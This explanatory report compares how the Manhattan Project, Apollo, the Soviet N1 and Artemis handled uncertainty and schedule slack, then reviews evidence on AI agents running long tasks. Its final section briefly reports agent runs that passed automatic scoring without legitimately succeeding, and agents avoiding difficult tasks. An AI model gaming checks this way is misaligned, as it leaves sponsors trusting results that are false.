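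The other surprise came at Hanford in September 1944. Soon after midnight on the 27th, the first large reactor ran at a higher power than any reactor before it. After about three hours its power began to fall, and then it stopped. Later it started again without repairs.

Physicists worked out the cause almost overnight. Splitting uranium produces radioactive iodine, which decays over several hours into xenon-135, and xenon-135 absorbs neutrons. As xenon built up, too few neutrons remained to sustain the chain reaction. Once the reactor stopped, the xenon decayed and the reaction could resume. Earlier reactors had run at too low a power for anyone to notice the effect.

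The remedy was more fuel, which would supply enough neutrons to outweigh the xenon, and the reactor happened to have room for it. The original design had 1,500 fuel channels, but engineers at DuPont, the chemical company that built Hanford, had raised the number to 2,004. Some scientists complained that this was too cautious, according to Atomic Archive's *Xenon Poisoning*. In an account published by the Nuclear Museum, one of the engineers recalled that they had feared the reactor would not reach its design power. They made the change just before the shield blocks left for Hanford. After start-up, radiation would have made drilling new channels impossible. Los Alamos received its first Hanford plutonium on 2 February 1945.

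DuPont's engineers protected the reactor against xenon poisoning without predicting it. They gave it a third more channels, which could make up for any moderate shortage of neutrons, whatever the cause. A second reactor of the same design would have stalled in the same way.

### What parallel routes buy

Suppose a project has three routes to its goal, each with an independent 40 percent chance of working. The chance that all three fail is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 percent, so the chance that at least one works is about 78 percent. A second route adds 24 percentage points to the chance of success, a third adds 14, a fourth 9 and a fifth 5. RAND's economists likewise concluded in the 1950s that the benefit of extra trials falls quickly beyond three or four.

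Routes are rarely independent. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance of an obstacle that would defeat all of them, such as a withdrawal of funds. If each route still has a 40 percent chance overall, it must succeed 53 percent of the time when the obstacle is absent. The chance that at least one of three works is then 0.75 × (1 − 0.47³), or 67 percent. The table repeats the calculation for other cases.

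| Chance of a shared obstacle | One route | Two routes | Three routes | Five routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 64% | 78% | 92% |
| 25% | 40% | 59% | 67% | 73% |
| 50% | 40% | 48% | 50% | 50% |

Adding routes cannot raise the chance of success above the chance that the shared obstacle is absent. If each route costs $400 million and the routes are independent, a third is worth paying for when success is worth more than about $2.8 billion. That threshold rises to $4.6 billion with a 25 percent chance of a shared obstacle, and to $25 billion with a 50 percent chance.

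The Manhattan Project's best hedge was pursuing both uranium and plutonium, because they were difficult for different reasons. Physicists understood uranium-235 fairly well but could hardly separate it, while plutonium was easier to extract but almost unknown. The uranium plants were less independent of one another. S-50 relied on K-25's power plant, for example, so a breakdown there could have stopped both. Every route depended on uranium ore, top priority for scarce equipment, and the assumption that the material would explode. In 1942 physicists estimated at least a 95 percent chance that uranium-235 would explode.

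Pursuing several routes at once can also save time, even when all of them would eventually work. In May 1942 Bush's deputy, James Conant, warned that five methods of making bomb material looked equally promising but that unforeseen delays might separate them by six months or a year. Choosing too early, he wrote, could mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". If the delays were spread evenly between zero and 12 months, a method picked at random would be six months late on average, while the fastest of the five would average two months late. Pursuing all five also avoids the optimizer's curse, because the sponsor chooses by results rather than by the most optimistic estimate.

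In July 1944, a planner looking for savings might well have cancelled plutonium, which was used in both the bomb tested in July 1945 and the one dropped on Nagasaki. Much of the project's spending looks unnecessary only in hindsight. Without the uranium plants, the site services at Oak Ridge and the heavy water, the project would have cost about $700 million.

### Trial and error against the controlled plan

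Project managers often trace their profession to the Manhattan Project and the missile programmes that followed. Lenfle and Loch argue in *Lost Roots* (2010) that the profession now teaches nearly the opposite of what those projects did. The standard model defines the goal and the system at the outset, then proceeds in phases, with a formal decision before each one. The Manhattan Project and the first ballistic missile projects began with goals that nobody yet knew how to reach, so they used trial and error and tried several approaches at once. When Lenfle and Loch tell experienced managers how these projects were actually run, the managers react "with distaste", according to an extract in Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* (2020).

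Lenfle (2011) adds that the usual theory of parallel trials is too simple because it reduces the manager's job to picking the winning route. Groves and Oppenheimer also combined routes, moved people between them and added one they had earlier rejected. Lenfle dates this change in approach to the crisis of mid-1944, but Groves had turned the diffusion plant into a feeder a year earlier. The earlier date helps Lenfle's argument because it means the leaders revised their plan before they were desperate.

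Managers could combine the uranium plants only because they all produced the same substance at different concentrations, so one plant could use another's output without redesign. Lenfle points out that managers could not have combined routes whose parts depended closely on one another. Someone also had to understand every route and have the authority to move money and staff between them, but because of secrecy, few people besides Groves and Oppenheimer could see the whole project.

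Lenfle and Loch are convincing about how the project worked, but the contrast between parallel trials and control is easy to exaggerate. Hanford survived because a cautious industrial firm insisted on a safety margin, a conventional engineering precaution. Other famous weapons projects did not all rely on parallel trials, either. Lenfle, Le Masson and Weil (2016), in *When Project Management Meets Design Theory*, found that the project to build Polaris, the Navy's submarine missile, concentrated on controlling the design process.

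The economist Richard Nelson, who used the atomic bomb as an example in 1959, recommended parallel development when nobody knows enough to choose a route and there is no time to try them in turn. If time is less important, it makes more sense to do more research first. Nelson also expected managers to run several routes while they were cheap and drop some as estimates improved, whereas Groves built full-scale factories. A government can't sensibly build three railways to see which is best, but it can pay for three designs or three trial tunnels.

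### The German programme

Fear of a German bomb drove the American effort. The 1942 committee thought Germany might be six months or a year ahead, but admitted such comparisons were "nearly pure speculation". Germany was in fact far behind. In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, Wellerstein writes that German scientists made some errors but were not too far from understanding the problem, though they never came close to industrial production.

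Known physics explains little of the difference, because scientists in both countries had read the same pre-war papers on fission. But it helps explain why money could buy a bomb at all. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved a controlled chain reaction by December 1942, before the government had spent most of the money. Much of the remaining work was in chemistry, metallurgy and building very large factories. About 80 percent of the project's spending went on producing fissile material, and 4 percent on Los Alamos.

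Industry and priority therefore explain more. DuPont, Union Carbide, General Electric and other large firms built and ran the plants, and the committee had warned that without the highest priority for materials, the work might not be worth continuing during the war. Germany's programme lacked priority, money and factories all at once, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The comparison also can't show that parallel routes beat a single one, because Germany never paid for even one at full scale.

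### Learning from a famous success

Lenfle chose the Manhattan Project partly because it was already the standard example of parallel trials, and because most innovative research projects are too secret to study. Those are reasonable grounds for a case study, but a case chosen this way can't show how often the method works. Suppose 100 programmes each pay for several unproven routes, and five become famous successes. Historians would find parallel trials in all five, and might never hear of the other 95. Scott's study of state schemes has the same problem in reverse, because it selects schemes that failed.

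Groves wrote that the Manhattan Project had no time to prove that one step worked before it started another. GAO blames the same practice for redesign and delay in modern weapons programmes. But Groves had alternatives when a step failed, and Lenfle describes his resources as almost unlimited. A sponsor who copied the haste without paying for alternatives would have nothing to fall back on when a step failed.

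The project also finished too late for its original purpose. Groves later recalled that Roosevelt asked him in late December 1944 whether the bomb could be used against Germany, and that he told Roosevelt it would not be ready until the summer. Germany surrendered in May 1945, more than two months before the first test. If the June 1942 forecast had been right, the United States would have had a bomb more than a year before the surrender.

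By then the factories were running, and finishing cost little compared with what the government had already spent. The target had also changed. According to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in September 1944 that a bomb might be used against Japan "after mature consideration". The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed well over 100,000 people, and historians still disagree about whether they were needed to end the war.

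## Apollo: a fixed deadline with room in the budget

In May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit to landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back before the end of the decade. The United States then had only 15 minutes of experience in human spaceflight, according to NASA. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on 20 July 1969, five months before the deadline, and the programme cost about a fifth more than Congress had been led to expect. Unlike the Manhattan Project, which also reached its goal, Apollo came close to its forecast.

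### The figure Webb gave Congress

NASA's first internal projection of Apollo's cost, in 1961, was $10 billion, according to Piers Bizony's book about NASA administrator James Webb, as summarised in *Costs of Apollo and the Shuttle Program*. Webb complained that his staff had assumed everything would work every time, and they raised the figure to $13 billion. He then told Congress that Apollo would cost more than $20 billion, and explained back at headquarters that he had "put an administrator's discount on it".

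This story may be oversimplified. According to *Reevaluating NASA's Priorities*, Webb had already quoted Kennedy more than $20 billion in April, before Kennedy chose the goal, and the figure was high enough to make him put off the decision. Promoters who understate costs do so to avoid that reaction.

Apollo's final cost was hard to establish. *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap* (Dreier, 2019) describes the notes of a meeting where cost estimators tried to agree on a figure and found the data "extremely sketchy". Dreier, who heads space policy at the advocacy group The Planetary Society, then rebuilt the total from NASA's yearly budget documents and published it in "An Improved Cost Analysis of the Apollo Program" (2022). It came to $25.8 billion for 1960 to 1973, within 1.5 percent of the official figure, according to the society's *Project Apollo Program Obligations* (2022).

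Consumer prices rose by about 8 percent between 1961 and 1966, the year of heaviest spending, so the total was about $23.8 billion in 1961 prices. In the table, the estimates are assumed to be in 1961 prices too.

| Baseline, 1961 | Estimate | Cost ratio | Ratio with inflation left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| First internal estimate | $10 billion | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Revised internal estimate | $13 billion | 1.8 | 2.0 |
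| Webb's figure to Congress | $20 billion | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The last row measures from the commitment to build, and its ratio of 1.2 is well below the average of 1.60 for aerospace projects in the Oxford table. The ratio falls to about 1.1 if we count only spending up to the first landing. *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (Dreier, 2026) puts that spending at about $290 billion in 2025 dollars, compared with $309 billion for the whole programme.

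Webb guessed at his margin because there were no earlier Moon landings to base it on. Even adding the average aerospace overrun to the first estimate would have given only $16 billion.

### Early money and a date with slack

The $20 billion gave Apollo room over the decade, but not in every year. By May 1962 NASA's offices had identified costs $425 million above the White House's budget request for the coming year. That November Brainerd Holmes, who ran human spaceflight, wanted to ask Congress for another $400 million. Webb refused because he did not want to risk Apollo's support there, and he also refused to take the money from science, according to Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before*. He had reason to worry, since his attempts to tie the president and Congress to a long-term commitment were largely unsuccessful, according to *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*.

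Still, Apollo's yearly funding grew tenfold within a few years, to a peak of roughly $42 billion in 2025 dollars. NASA's own staff grew from about 10,000 in 1960 to nearly 35,000 in 1964. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* argues that having the money early, while the hardest engineering problems were unsolved, helped Apollo succeed, and that few later NASA programmes have had that advantage. The group lobbies for space funding, but the reasoning is sound. Suppose a programme has $10 billion of work to do and also spends $1 billion a year keeping its teams and factories going. With $6 billion a year, it finishes in two years and costs $12 billion, but with $2 billion a year it takes ten years and costs $20 billion.

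Apollo's managers also aimed for a date well before Kennedy's. In late 1962 Webb told the president that NASA could meet a late 1967 target with the money it expected. Meeting a late 1966 target would mean working on an "all-out crash basis" and spending about $1.7 billion more over two years. The landing came about 19 months after the 1967 target, so Apollo took about a quarter longer than its managers had planned. It still met the public deadline because they had left two years of slack.

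### Decisions that protected the date

NASA first had to choose how to get to the Moon. In *direct ascent*, one enormous rocket would launch a spacecraft that would land whole on the Moon and fly home. In a second plan, smaller rockets would launch parts for assembly in Earth orbit, but the crew would still land the entire spacecraft. In July 1962 NASA chose *lunar orbit rendezvous*, in which the main spacecraft stayed in orbit around the Moon while a small lander took astronauts to the surface.

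The saving follows from the rocket equation:

starting mass ÷ final mass = e^(change in speed ÷ exhaust speed).

Landing from lunar orbit and returning to it each require a change in speed of about 2 kilometres per second, and the engines' exhaust left at about 3. A craft must therefore start each leg with e^(2/3), or 1.95, times the mass it ends with, which makes 3.8 times for the round trip. Every kilogram that makes the trip needs about 2.8 kilograms of propellant. The capsule that carried the crew home weighed about 5.6 tonnes, so leaving it in orbit saved nearly 16 tonnes of propellant, about a third of the mass a Saturn V rocket could send to the Moon.

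The objection was that two spacecraft would have to find each other a quarter of a million miles from help, and in 1962 nobody had brought two spacecraft together anywhere. But the plan meant that NASA needed a new skill instead of a bigger rocket, and astronauts could practise that skill near Earth. They did so from 1965 in the Gemini programme, which cost $1.3 billion.

George Mueller, who replaced Holmes in 1963, asked two experienced engineers for a private assessment of the schedule. They gave Apollo about a one in ten chance of landing by the end of the decade. Engineers had planned to fly the Saturn V's first stage with dummy upper stages, then add the real ones flight by flight. Mueller ordered "all-up" testing instead, in which every stage was live from the first launch. If each of three stages has a 90 percent chance of working, the first all-up flight has a 73 percent chance of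 proving all three, while the gradual method needs at least three flights. At 50 percent per stage, the chance falls to 12.5 percent, and most launches would fail before testing the third stage.

All-up testing made sense only because NASA had tested so much on the ground. The first-stage engines had tended to burn unevenly and destroy themselves, so engineers set off small bombs inside running engines to check that the flame steadied. They also fired every complete first stage on a stand before its launch. The first Saturn V flew almost perfectly in November 1967. The second, in April 1968, shook badly, lost two engines and could not restart its third stage. Engineers worked out the causes from flight data and ground tests, and the third Saturn V carried three astronauts to the Moon.

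That flight, Apollo 8, was originally supposed to test the lander in Earth orbit, but by August 1968 the lander was late. George Low, who managed the spacecraft, proposed sending the crew around the Moon without the lander. This tested navigation, communications and the return to Earth months earlier than planned, and kept the lander's delay from holding up everything else. Such a change requires spare hardware as well as nerve. When Apollo 7 splashed down that October, the rocket for Apollo 8 was already on the launch pad and the one for Apollo 9 was waiting indoors.

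### The fire

On 27 January 1967 Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee died when their capsule caught fire during a rehearsal on the launch pad. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, which makes materials such as nylon and Velcro burn fiercely. The hatch opened inwards, so the rising pressure held it shut. Because the rocket held no fuel, NASA had not classed the test as hazardous.

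The danger was foreseeable. Engineers knew how things burn in oxygen, and in 1965 a NASA review had criticised the capsule's builder, North American Aviation, for delays and poor workmanship. Haste probably contributed, but the oxygen atmosphere would have put the crew at risk on any schedule.

Afterwards, North American protected the wiring, removed most of the flammable material and built a hatch that opened outwards within seconds. NASA replaced part of the cabin's oxygen with nitrogen while the spacecraft was on the pad. Low set up a board that met weekly and had to approve each change to the spacecraft, which stopped engineers from altering one part without telling the people responsible for adjoining parts.

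Apollo's first crewed flight slipped by about 20 months, from February 1967 to October 1968. Two years of slack was barely enough to cover the delay, and the lander and the Saturn V needed part of that time anyway. If Kennedy had promised a landing by the end of 1967, the same programme would have been judged a failure.

### The Soviet N1

The Soviet Union also built a Moon rocket, the N1, and launched it four times between February 1969 and November 1972. Every flight failed while the first stage was still firing. The second rocket fell back and destroyed its launch pad 17 days before Armstrong's landing. The government later cancelled the programme.

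Soviet leaders did not commit to a landing until August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy did. They also divided the work between rival design bureaus, one of which was preparing its own flight around the Moon. Sergei Korolev, the N1's chief designer, fell out with Valentin Glushko, the leading engine designer, over which propellants to use. Korolev turned instead to a maker of aircraft engines. Its rocket engines were smaller, so the N1's first stage needed 30 of them, compared with five on the Saturn V. Korolev died in 1966. The N1 had far less money than Apollo, though comparisons of spending are rough because Soviet prices were not market prices.

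To save time and money, the Soviets never built a stand that could fire the whole first stage. They also could not test each engine, because the early ones could not run twice, so they fired a few from each batch and installed the others. If each engine has a 99 percent chance of working, all five on a Saturn V work 95 percent of the time, but all 30 on an N1 work only 74 percent. The N1 could lose a few engines and keep flying, but not if one exploded or if the control system shut down neighbouring engines by mistake.

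The N1 also flew with live upper stages from its first launch, so Mueller's all-up method failed in one programme and worked in the other. The most plausible reason is the difference in ground testing. A test stand would probably have exposed several of the N1's engine and control faults. It would not have caught them all, because the third rocket went into a roll its designers had not foreseen, caused partly by the flow of gas around its base in flight.

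The late start explains why the Soviet Union lost the race, but not why the N1 never worked. Divided authority also mattered. Despite its planned economy, the Soviet Union directed its Moon programme less centrally than the United States did. NASA's centres disagreed too, and the one in Huntsville, Alabama, which built the rockets, at first favoured assembly in Earth orbit. But NASA headquarters could settle the question for everyone, which Korolev could not do.

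We can't work out how much each of these differences contributed by comparing only two programmes, because all of the differences favoured the same programme. They are also linked, since more money or an earlier start might have made the test stand possible. A useful comparison would need a well-funded programme with divided authority, or a poorly funded one that tested thoroughly.

### Polaris and the charts

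Apollo's managers used *PERT*, the Program Evaluation and Review Technique, a planning method already famous from the Navy's Polaris missile programme. The Navy put Polaris to sea in November 1960, years ahead of its original plan, and gave PERT much of the credit.

PERT links every task to the tasks that must come before it. For each task, the people responsible give an optimistic time a, a most likely time m and a pessimistic time b, and the expected time is (a + 4m + b) ÷ 6. Estimates of 4, 6 and 14 weeks give an expected time of 7 weeks. Planners then add up the expected times along every chain of tasks. The longest chain, the *critical path*, sets the finishing date.

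The method relies on people's estimates of their own work, so it is open to the planning fallacy. It also concentrates on one chain of tasks. If five chains each have an independent 50 percent chance of finishing by month 24, the chance that all five will finish by then is only about 3 percent, but a planner who follows just one of them will put it at 50 percent.

In *The Polaris System Development* (1972), the political scientist Harvey Sapolsky found that PERT had little to do with how the Navy ran the programme. Engineers and contractors resisted it or ignored it, and for a long time it covered only part of the work. But its computers and coloured charts persuaded Congress and the Pentagon that the Polaris office was exceptionally well managed, so outsiders mostly left the office alone. Sapolsky credited the programme's success more to its high priority, its independence and its skill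 in bureaucratic politics. The Navy also accepted a first missile with a shorter range than it had wanted, and improved the missile later.

Apollo's managers barely used PERT, which is a reason not to credit its charts for the programme's success, though the method might help in another programme. The protection also mattered. Webb guarded Apollo's standing in Congress just as carefully, and Holmes's request for $400 million would have put that standing at risk.

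### Artemis

NASA has been trying to return astronauts to the Moon since 2017, under the programme now called Artemis. In 2019 the White House moved the first landing forward from 2028 to 2024, but the date has since slipped back to 2028. In April 2026 four astronauts flew around the Moon on Artemis II. NASA had planned to land Artemis III, but in February 2026 changed it to a test in Earth orbit of docking with one or both of the landers that SpaceX and Blue Origin are building. NASA (2026) plans to fly it in 2027. Aerospace America's *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (2026) reports a summer target, though Wall's *NASA lays out plan for Artemis 3 moon-lander test flight* (2026) says there is no firm date. Artemis IV would make the first landing in early 2028.

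The table draws mainly on Dreier's comparison and on GAO's *NASA* (2026), a yearly review of the agency's major projects.

| | Apollo | Artemis |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment to first landing | 1961 to 1969 | 2017 to 2028 (planned) |
| Spending up to first landing, 2025 dollars | $290 billion | $105 billion (projected) |
| NASA civil servants | 10,000, rising to 35,000 | About 18,000, falling to 14,000 |
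| Pace of flights | Apollo 7 to Apollo 11 in nine months | Nearly 3.5 years from Artemis I to Artemis II |

Artemis has received about $6 billion a year on average, and for most of its life the amount stayed about the same whatever problems it faced. Dreier thinks the lack of an early surge matters more than the smaller total, since Artemis can use existing launch sites and commercial rockets that Apollo didn't have. In 2025 NASA also lost nearly 22 percent of its civil servants, and 25 of its 36 major projects reported being affected.

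NASA's current administrator, Jared Isaacman, puts more of the blame on NASA. In a speech reproduced in Cowing's *Comments By NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman On 23 October 2026* (2026), he criticised programmes that were "too big to fail, too costly to succeed" and designs that catered to suppliers' lobbying. Isaacman was mostly describing his predecessors' decisions, but there is evidence for his criticism. NASA's Office of Inspector General (NASA OIG, 2026) reports that the agency plans to cancel or repurpose four Artemis systems with contracts worth $5.9 billion, including a new upper stage and a launch tower. Together, these systems had already incurred billions in extra costs and years of delay. Orion, the crew capsule, flew its first crew three years late and about $3.5 billion over its $6.8 billion baseline, which put its cost at about 1.5 times the baseline without adjusting for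 inflation.

The landers have kept to their budgets better than to their schedules. NASA OIG's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks* found that SpaceX's fixed-price contract had grown by 6 percent and Blue Origin's by less than 1 percent. NASA still expects to spend over $18 billion on landers by 2030, and both companies are late. As of May 2026, SpaceX had not yet shown that it could move propellant between spacecraft in orbit, which its landing plan requires. Nobody knows how many refuelling flights its lander, Starship, will need, according to *Do we know how many Starship launches SpaceX will need* (Dinner, 2026). If it needs ten and each has a 95 percent chance of success, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one fails. SpaceX could send another tanker, so a failure might delay the mission rather than end it, but a date in early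 2028 leaves little time for delays. Apollo's planners met their deadline partly by making the lander small. Starship is meant to carry far more to the surface, so Artemis is attempting a harder job than Apollo did while spending less.

Testing is another difference. The Inspector General found that the landers' uncrewed trial flights would not follow the "test like you fly" principle, according to *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS*. The spacesuits are also delayed. *NASA OIG: Agency Faces Spacesuit Gap* reports that the original schedules were unrealistic and that only one supplier is left.

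The 2026 changes bring Artemis closer to Apollo's methods. Artemis III now resembles Apollo 9, which tested the lander near Earth before anyone relied on it at the Moon. NASA has also dropped the upgraded rocket in favour of a standard one that it hopes to launch every year, and it will choose between the two landers only after testing them, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026). An essay in The New Atlantis dismisses the wish to repeat the Apollo model as an ideology, but that criticism applies better to copying a single, very expensive rush to the Moon than to flying often and testing in steps.

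NASA has not copied Apollo's room for error. Apollo's managers aimed for a date two years before Kennedy's deadline, with yearly budgets that had risen tenfold. The 2028 date is both the public promise and the working target, and the White House has asked Congress to cut NASA's budget by 23 percent for 2027. GAO recommended in 2019 that NASA estimate the full cost of the first landing mission, but NASA had still not done so by May 2026.

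## How well AI systems have planned and run large projects so far

Nobody has yet given an AI system a project the size of the Apollo program, so the evidence comes from much smaller work, nearly all on computers. An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and reacting to the results. Agents can now finish long technical tasks when a computer can check the answer, but they do worse when a person has to judge the work.

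### How long a task agents can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. METR pays professionals to complete software tasks, records how long they take, and runs an agent on each task six times. It then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The *50 percent time horizon* is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50 percent. This length refers to the human's working time, not the agent's. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

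*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest results. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This is faster than some specialists expected. In January, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) forecast that models would be able to finish 24-hour tasks by the end of the year, with about a one in five chance of more than 40 hours.

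The trend is better established than the time horizon of any one model. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which used different tasks, estimated 38 hours for the same model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent whatever the assumptions. However, a plausible systematic error in the human completion times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. This problem is worse for METR's new long tasks, because most of their human times are estimated rather than measured.

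Successive doublings of AI time horizons may not represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

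### What a 50 percent success rate hides

An agent that fails half the time is not one that a sponsor could leave alone. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* summarises a METR report from May 2026, which put the 50 percent horizon of the best public models at about 12 hours and their 80 percent horizon at about 1.5 hours. We can use those two figures to estimate the horizon at other success rates. METR's curve has the form

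p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b),

where p is the chance of success, t is the task length, h is the 50 percent horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At 1.5 hours, t/h is 1/8 and p is 0.8, which requires b to be 2/3. Solving for t gives t = h × ((1 − p)/p)^1.5.

| Required chance of success | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1.5 hours |
| 90% | 27 minutes |
| 95% | 9 minutes |
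| 99% | 44 seconds |

The last three rows are extrapolations. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* does not report a 99 percent horizon because doing so would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The 50 and 80 percent horizons have grown at similar rates, so the gap between them is not closing.

Letting an AI agent retry failed tasks helps less than we might expect. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that an agent using GPT-5, an older model, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, its success rate is 50 percent with one attempt per task and only 66 percent with five. If it instead had a 50 percent chance of success on every attempt at every task, five attempts would give 97 percent.

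A project's sponsor also needs a way to catch failures that automatic scoring misses. The May report found that on tasks longer than eight hours, at least 16 percent of the runs that passed automatic scoring were not legitimate successes.

A megaproject takes thousands of years of human labour, but an AI system would not need a time horizon that long to direct one. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and much of a megaproject can be divided in the same way. The horizon needed depends more on the longest task that cannot be split up, which may be keeping the design, contracts and schedule consistent with one another.

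### Work that somebody has to judge

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and the people it times are as new to the work as the agent is. METR acknowledges that most jobs rely on knowledge of earlier decisions and of other people, so in November it added some tasks with no automatic score. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems for METR's researchers, who judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

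Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from a year earlier, when every model was clearly below it. That rating is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless METR's bar was lower than what its researchers would need in practice. There are also too few judgment tasks to estimate a growth rate.

In October 2026 Epoch AI, the research group whose data centre estimates appear above, tested six models on 11 tasks drawn from its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the standards that Epoch would apply to an employee. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at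 open-ended work. When Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic from examples of Epoch's style, it included too much information, while a human designer produced a clean, simple chart.

The November round tested newer models, but none of the six met the employee standard on any task (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which would be a serious fault in a system reviewing people's designs.

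"None on any task" understates what AI can do, because Epoch removed a basic chart-making exercise from the test once Fable 5.1 could usually make a good enough chart at the first attempt. Epoch has since handed part of that work to AI. If it keeps replacing such tasks, models could fail everything in the test while taking over more of the office's work. But an average of 82 percent doesn't mean that AI has eliminated 82 percent of the labour, since a person still has to find and fix the mistakes.

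Naam (2026), an author and investor, gives a more pessimistic estimate in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the data imply a horizon of about nine minutes at Google and 12 to 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam calculates that extrapolating METR's chart gives horizons 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

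The direction of this finding is credible, because OpenAI itself reported in November that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones. The size of the gap is less certain, because Naam's comparison converts scores on Epoch's index into METR hours instead of using measured horizons, and because some of the employees' tasks may have been impossible. If 15 percent of them were impossible as written, a model would have to complete 94 percent of the rest to succeed on 80 percent overall, which on the curve above cuts the horizon from 90 minutes to 11. Impossible tasks could therefore account for a factor of eight in the gap, which would leave a factor of four or five.

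### Software built by teams of agents

The largest things that AI agents have built with little supervision are computer programs. In early 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that they produced 100,000 lines of code in nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000. The compiler can compile the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor.

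The agents chose their own tasks, with no human or AI manager assigning them. Each agent claimed a task by writing the task's name in a shared folder so that no other agent would take it. Carlini wrote the tests that the agents used to check their progress, but did not supervise the coding. The $20,000 does not include the labour of writing those tests.

This arrangement worked while there were many separate tests to fix, but stopped working when the agents tried to compile Linux, a single large task. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established compiler, to compile most of the Linux files, chosen at random, and the new compiler to compile the rest. If the result failed, the fault had to be in the files the new compiler had handled, so different agents could work on different faults.

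The finished compiler relied on GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it produced ran more slowly than those from GCC with every optimisation switched off. Towards the end of the project, new features often broke old ones. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler system, reviewed the code and called it a "competent textbook implementation", according to Willison, a programmer who writes about AI. Lattner thought that AI had automated implementation and that this made design and stewardship more important.

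Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, ran larger teams. Its *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) describes hundreds of agents that worked for about a week on a web browser and wrote more than a million lines of code. In Cursor's first design, all the agents were equal and locked the files they were changing. Twenty agents did only as much work as two or three because most of them were waiting for locks, a slowdown similar to the one Brooks's law describes in human teams. The agents also avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

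Cursor did better with a hierarchy. *Planner* agents divided up the work, *worker* agents each finished one piece without communicating with the others, and a *judge* decided whether to continue. But the browser is weaker evidence than its million lines of code suggest. Outside programmers who downloaded the code soon after the announcement found that it did not compile, and it relied on existing libraries for some functions. A sponsor would want to know how much of the code worked, which the line count does not measure.

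### When more agents help

Controlled studies support the idea that the structure of the task matters more than the number of agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared one agent with four kinds of team in 180 combinations of model, task and organisation. The teams had the same tools and the same limit on computation as the single agent, so they could not do better just by using more computation.

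A team of agents with a central coordinator scored 81 percent higher than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents could examine revenue, costs and markets separately. Every kind of team scored 39 to 70 percent lower than a single agent on a planning task in the video game Minecraft, where each step changes what is possible next. Messages between agents used part of the fixed budget, leaving less for reasoning about the steps. Teams also tended to help little once a single agent could succeed about 45 percent of the time. That threshold comes from 2025 models, but it suggests that the same task may need fewer agents as they improve.

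A large project contains both kinds of work. Checking 10,000 drawings for errors resembles the financial task, while deciding the order in which ten contractors enter a station resembles the game. The study's tasks are much smaller, so its percentages don't apply to large projects, but a planner could use the distinction to decide where to use more agents.

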